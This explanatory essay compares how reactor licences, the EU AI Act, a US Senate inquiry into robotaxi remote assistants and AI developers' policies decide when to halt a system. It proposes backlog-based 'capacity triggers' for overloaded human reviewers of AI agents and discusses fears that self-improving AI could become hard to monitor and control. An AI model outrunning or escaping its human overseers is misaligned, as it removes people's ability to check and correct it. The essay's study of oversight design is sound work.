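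Who may restart a reactor depends on why it stopped. If equipment was unavailable, the plant can generally resume once the equipment works again. If the reactor exceeded a safety limit, it must stay shut down until the NRC authorises a restart, and the company has to record the cause and what it did to prevent a repeat. A software company could similarly let the review team restart agents after an overload but require approval from a separate security team after an incident.

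In an emergency, staff may depart from the licence only if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would clearly protect people equally well. At least one licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. A separate clause covers national security emergencies, but neither clause allows a plant to break its limits just to sell more electricity. Peach Bottom's licence also requires that people who train operators, handle radiation safety or check quality have enough freedom within the organisation to ensure "their independence from operating pressures".

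Such strict rules are easier to justify for reactors, where an accident could harm thousands of people, than for code changes that a developer can undo in a minute. They make more sense for agents whose mistakes are permanent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require competent reviewers with the power to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't explicitly require enough of them. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support".

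Support could reasonably include enough time and colleagues, but neither article sets a maximum workload or a test for overload. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This doubles the review each match needs but does not ensure that the organisation has enough reviewers.

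Two other duties in Article 26 could support a capacity trigger. Organisations must follow the supplier's instructions, which could include a maximum review load. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty applies before any harm occurs, so a severe overload might be enough to trigger it. Neither article specifies who may restart the system.

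None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and according to Data Protection Report (2026) they will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. Standalone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category, so the team of six could not rely on the Act for its power to stop the agents.

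The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, so it is closer to a harm trigger than to an overload trigger.

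### The inquiry into robotaxi assistants

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles about the remote workers who assist the vehicles. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to disclose how often these workers intervene. Without this arrival rate, outsiders can't calculate the workers' utilisation, even when a company reveals how many it employs.

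Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies reported average one-way communication delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 250 milliseconds for its overseas assistants and 150 for its domestic ones. Several companies said their vehicles would typically pull off the road if they couldn't reach an assistant in time. Delay triggers these stops, as it would under a limit on backlog age. But Markey's report describes them as a response to connection problems, whereas the Waymo cars that blocked San Francisco intersections during the blackout had been waiting in a queue.

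The companies also said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by describing a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Adding assistants would shorten the queue, but it would prevent this kind of error only if the assistant had been rushing.

When he published the report on March 31, Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and promised a bill. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said the bill would cover the assistants' location and qualifications, communication delays and reporting, but did not mention a limit on vehicles per assistant.

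China has set such a limit. In December 2023, its Ministry of Transport published trial guidelines that require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. The comparison is rough, because China's remote operators replace a safety driver in the car, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests. Like a limit on agents per reviewer, a fixed ratio also doesn't account for how often each vehicle asks for help.

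### What AI developers have promised

The 2025 editions of the main safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for a pause based on how far reviewers or monitoring staff have fallen behind. They rely mainly on capability triggers, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give serious help with making biological weapons. A capability trigger could fail to fire during an overload, because running ten times as many copies of a model can overwhelm reviewers without making the model more capable.

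Anthropic announced several voluntary steps in November 2026, but reviewer overload doesn't trigger any of them either. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and alignment. No incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which automatically filter harmful use. That pause depends on how well the classifiers work, not on the size of the reviewers' backlog.

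Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, after moving dozens earlier. This could relieve overloaded overseers by adding people to check the models and by slowing the work that needs checking. But Anthropic has given no figures for either effect, and many of these staff may build safeguards rather than do reviews.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

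Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would slow the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles, including a speed limit on AI that helps to build better AI. According to *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei's other principles include mandatory testing, with the power to block both releases and internal training, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

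These rules differ in what starts a halt and in what ends it:

| Rule | What starts the halt | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity trigger | Too much work waiting for review | The backlog falls to the reset point |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The company's own decision | The company is satisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | It finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Fourteen days pass |
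| Amodei's proposed capability thresholds | Capabilities grow without matching gains in safety and security | Safety and security catch up |

Amodei opposes a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links his call for a slowdown to fears that self-improving AI could become hard to monitor and control. That reasoning is close to the argument for a capacity trigger, though it applies to whole companies rather than a single review queue.

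Other major developers backed Amodei's first call for a slower pace in September, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. More than 1,100 people at AI companies had already signed a letter in July warning that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace", as quoted by The AI Daily Brief. But supporters don't all agree on who should decide. In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

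*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some objections go back to June, when Anthropic first said the world should have the option to slow down or pause. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a slowdown "literally impossible" and said Elon Musk would never agree to one. The article also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, and that the company did not answer questions about how a slowdown or pause would work.

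The November plan addresses some of this. A federal law would bind Musk's company whether or not he agreed, but not developers in China. The plan also gives more detail on how the brake would work. As for Anthropic's motives, Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company is giving something up. But Parekh reports that its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have seen the steps as costly.

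A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but its length doesn't depend on how much testing a model needs. Suppose evaluators can do 40 hours of testing a day. If a new model needs 3,000 hours, a 60-day wait ends with a fifth of the testing unfinished. If another needs only 400, the evaluators finish in ten days and the company waits 50 more, though the extra time may still help outsiders prepare.

A wait that lasted until the tests were finished would better match the time the work takes, but a company could shorten it by running fewer tests. The law could instead set a minimum wait of 60 days and extend it until independent evaluators had completed an agreed list of tests. An understaffed evaluation team could then hold up a model indefinitely, so the law would also have to specify who pays for more evaluators and who can end the wait if they still fall behind.
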